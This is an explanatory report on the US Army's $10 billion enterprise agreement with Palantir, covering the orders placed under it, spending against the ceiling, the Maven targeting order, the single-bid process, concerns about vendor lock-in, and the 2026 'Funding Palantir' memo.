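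When the Army announced the Palantir deal, Moyer said it was negotiating at least 10 to 15 more. The largest agreement to follow was with Anduril, Palantir's partner on TITAN. The U.S. Army (2026) announced that agreement on 13 March 2026, with a ceiling of $20 billion over ten years, the last five optional. It replaced more than 120 procurement actions across the Department of War and, like Palantir's agreement, offers lower prices for larger quantities and further discounts as annual spending rises. But it covers hardware as well as software, so the Army was able to use it for Anduril's share of the TITAN production order.

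The Army published its $5.3 billion savings estimate two days before Anduril's contract, which replaced more procurement actions than the 118 contracts behind the estimate. The estimate therefore almost certainly excludes Anduril's contract. The Army expects the next round of enterprise contracts to replace hundreds more.

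## What has been bought under the agreement, and the dispute over competition

By spring 2026, government agencies had obligated about $620 million under the enterprise agreement, roughly 6% of its $10 billion ceiling. More than 40% of that money was for Maven, the US military's targeting software. Palantir was the only bidder for the agreement, and critics warn that the military is coming to depend on technology companies it cannot easily replace.

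### Orders large and small

The Army placed the Maven order in November 2025 for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Federal Compass lists it at $252.5 million. The obligation had risen to $270.1 million by 24 March 2026, according to Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC* (2026), a copy of the federal spending record. The order runs until 31 May 2029.

The table gives the six largest orders on record, with the latest figure for each.

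| What the order pays for | Obligated | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System, for the Pentagon's AI office | $270.1 million | 24 March 2026 | Voidly |
| Army Vantage | $68.9 million | 12 February 2026 | Voidly |
| Licences for the Navy | $62.7 million | 5 March 2026 | HigherGov |
| Software for Army Forces Command | $52.0 million | 19 December 2025 | Voidly |
| "Unified Universe of Transactions", for the whole department | $45.2 million | 9 February 2026 | Voidly |
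| Army intelligence software (Capability Drop 2) | $16.5 million | 13 March 2026 | HigherGov |

Auditors use "universe of transactions" to mean a complete list of an organisation's transactions, so the $45.2 million order is probably for accounting.

Orders can grow quickly after an agency places them. An order for Forces Command, which prepares Army combat units for deployment, was worth $10.0 million in August 2025, according to HigherGov, and grew fivefold in four months. The Navy's order rose from $56.0 million, according to Voidly, to $62.7 million within a month.

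Some of the smaller orders have little to do with combat:

- In September 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency paid $2.0 million for six months of evaluation licences for its financial operations (HigherGov).
- In February 2026 the Army ordered new screens for its Logistics Modernization Program for $4.2 million (HigherGov).
- In March 2026 it ordered software for personnel data. HigherGov gives the price as $2.9 million, but Govly's *Delivery Order Awarded to Palantir USG for Personnel Data Environment Support* gives $750,000.
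- NASA placed a four-month order for $2.1 million, also in March (HigherGov). The U.S. Army had mentioned only defence agencies as buyers when it announced the agreement.

In September 2026, the Army awarded Palantir a $48.1 million contract for ammunition-tracking software, which may not have been bought under the enterprise agreement. *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Palantir won the contract against other companies in a six-week contest, but does not link it to the agreement. A link is possible because an office can hold a competition and then order through the agreement, but there is not enough evidence to count the money as spending under it.

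### Spending against the ceiling

In May 2026 Federal Compass put total obligations at $414.1 million, about 4% of the ceiling. That figure is too low. The site listed no Defense Department order placed after 30 December 2025, and it counted less than a third of the Vantage order. Other records add about $205 million:

- $62.7 million for the Navy's licences
- $47.7 million more for Vantage
- $45.2 million for the "Unified Universe of Transactions"
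- $17.6 million more for Maven
- $32.2 million for six smaller orders, including a $4.5 million purchase by the Army's contracting office at Redstone Arsenal (HigherGov) and a separate $1.1 million Maven order for Army Sustainment Command (HigherGov).

The total of about $620 million is a minimum, because it may leave out other orders. Most of the figures in it date from February and March 2026.

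If agencies spent evenly up to the ceiling, they would obligate $1 billion a year, or about $667 million in the eight months to the end of March 2026. Actual obligations were 7% below that, but most of the money for the three-and-a-half-year Maven order was obligated at the start. Without Maven, obligations were about $350 million, roughly half the even pace. An even pace would have required more than $1.3 billion by December 2026, but no public source gives a total later than March.

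### What the Maven order means

The Army presented the agreement mainly as a way to simplify its own purchasing, but through the Maven order it now also supplies targeting software to the whole military. Every combatant command (a headquarters that directs US forces in a region or for a particular function) already used Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

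That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a program of record, with stable funding. The decision "locks in long-term use" of the software, according to LexisNexis' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more users access to Maven. If the full sum went through the enterprise agreement, Maven alone would push spending under the agreement above $1 billion that year, but Congress may approve less, and the Pentagon could use other contracts.

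Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials partly blamed over-reliance on AI for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

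### Why there was only one bid

On Friday 23 May 2025 the Army announced that it intended to negotiate an agreement with Palantir. Other companies had until the following Wednesday to respond, with the Memorial Day holiday in between. The Army argued in the notice, copied by HigherGov, that "only Palantir can directly provide the full suite of their commercial solutions" and also hold the necessary security approvals.

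Few companies could dispute that, since almost any company could say the same of its own products. The Army asked who could sell it Palantir's software, rather than who could best combine its data. With TITAN, by contrast, it had paid Palantir and Raytheon to build competing prototypes before choosing between them.

HigherGov classes the agreement as sole-source, on the legal ground that only one supplier can meet the need, but according to the Pentagon's notice, the Army invited bids over the internet. HigherGov also cites sole-source procedures for at least ten of the orders, including those for Navy and NASA licences.

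An agency can meet this test more easily once it uses a product. For example, an office that wants a printer can invite several manufacturers to bid. If the printer it buys accepts only the manufacturer's own cartridges, the office can later truthfully say that only one company can supply them.

Maven followed a similar path. Palantir developed it under a contract it won competitively in September 2020, worth up to $91.2 million. In April 2023 the Army sought another five months of licences without competition. Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023), which the Army released with many passages blacked out, gives the reasons. Palantir had built Maven on its proprietary platform, so the military had to license that platform to keep using Maven. A replacement would have taken several years to develop, and the rival products that officials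 reviewed would have needed dozens, if not hundreds, of extra connections to data sources.

Officials had been looking at alternatives for about two years. But they wanted to buy from Palantir when they wrote the justification, which gave them a reason to stress how hard it would be to switch. The justification also describes the market in 2023, and better rivals may have appeared since. Even so, it is the best public evidence of what replacing Maven would involve.

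### The case about lock-in

Critics worry about vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or disruptive to replace. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the military's reliance on AI companies to decades of privatisation and cites the example of Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first of their kind on classified military networks. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts after it refused to loosen limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Eight months later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

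Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has a commercial interest in the change looking smooth. Even if he is right, that is weak evidence of how easily the military could replace Palantir. Palantir's software can connect to models from different companies, so a customer can change the model and keep everything else. A customer that drops Palantir has to replace the system that connects its data, models and users.

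The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the Pentagon may not have the data it needs to monitor proprietary AI systems. Without that data, the Army would struggle to judge whether a competitor's product was better. The center also found few safeguards to ensure proper accounting of costs.

The Army's data chief had expected competition over Vantage's successor to help the Army get a fair price, but the agreement's volume discounts could discourage such competition. If the Army moved a fifth of its purchases to a rival, it might lose part of its discount on the other four-fifths, so the rival would have to beat Palantir's price by enough to cover the loss.

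European defence ministries are already looking for alternatives to Palantir because they want to rely less on American technology, according to *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026). The US Army does not share that concern, but if the ministries find good substitutes, it will be harder to argue that only one company can do the work.

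### The Army's reply

Army officials say the agreement does not shut out competitors. Danielle Moyer of the Army Contracting Command told reporters that "robust competition is still a thing", according to DefenseScoop. She said the Army would still hold competitions for future programmes. If a winning company used Palantir's software, the Army would buy that software through the agreement to get the discount.

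The Army made the same promise about future programmes in its notice. The version on HigherGov adds that the agreement will give no competitive advantage. The version on BidNet Direct omits that sentence but includes a promise of consistent Army data rights and an open system design, which should make it easier to connect other companies' products.

The Army does not have to buy anything beyond the undisclosed minimum. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer, said it could "gracefully exit" a platform without losing a large upfront investment.

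Palantir had to compete for the ammunition contract, which supports the promise about new programmes. But the promise does not cover existing systems, and three of those (Maven, Vantage and the Army's intelligence software) account for more than half of the known spending. The Army has also put the competition for Vantage's successor on hold.

The claim that Palantir gains no advantage is less convincing. The Army itself cited the software's existing connections to hundreds of military systems as a reason for the agreement. A competitor would have to build those connections or persuade the Army to pay for them.

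Garciga is right about leaving as far as the contract goes. Most of the orders with public end dates last a year or less, so the Army could let them expire. Replacing the software would cost more. Under the 2020 Maven contract, the government kept its rights to the data it put into the system but got no rights to the code Palantir developed. It could take the data to a new supplier, who would have to rebuild the tools and connections. The military would probably need to keep paying for Maven during that work.

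Users would need retraining too. The Army's intelligence school has a three-year order, worth up to $6.8 million, to build Palantir's software into 13 courses, according to HigherGov. If each of Maven's 100,000 users needed just one day to learn a replacement, the training would take about 400 years of working time. The right to stop buying therefore offers real protection in a six-month trial, such as the one at the Defense Information Systems Agency, but much less with Maven.

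### The August 2026 memo

On 4 August 2026 Feinberg issued a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir". He told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services by 31 March 2027 and to look for ways to fund more until the end of 2028. According to Vincent, Feinberg wrote that the company was helping the Pentagon understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions, but he did not specify the products or the source of the money. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, described the document as a draft.

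Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that Feinberg also did not name a contract or justify avoiding competition. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* that the permitted grounds include urgency, national security and there being only one responsible supplier.

An unnamed Pentagon official told Vincent that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department routinely issued similar memos for many companies, but declined to give another example. Officials who have orders to fund a particular company have little reason to look for another, even though a planning memo is not a contract and an office could supply the legal justification when it makes the purchase.

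The $620 million total does not include the $243.9 million because no public source links it to the enterprise agreement. If the Pentagon did spend all of the $243.9 million under the agreement, the total would rise by about 40%.

### Protests, audits and Congress

There is no public record of a bid protest against the enterprise agreement or of an independent audit of it. Palantir itself protested in May 2026 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had refused to consider a commercial product for its new data analytics system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The argument resembles the one that won Palantir its 2016 lawsuit against the Army. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026) lists a Palantir protest against the agency, most likely the same one, as dismissed. GAO can dismiss a protest on procedural grounds or because the agency has changed its plans, so the dismissal does not show who was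 right.

Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, are preparing to investigate Palantir's government contracts, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). Palantir has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, to advise on its government business. Tester says the role does not involve lobbying. No committee has announced an inquiry into the enterprise agreement itself.
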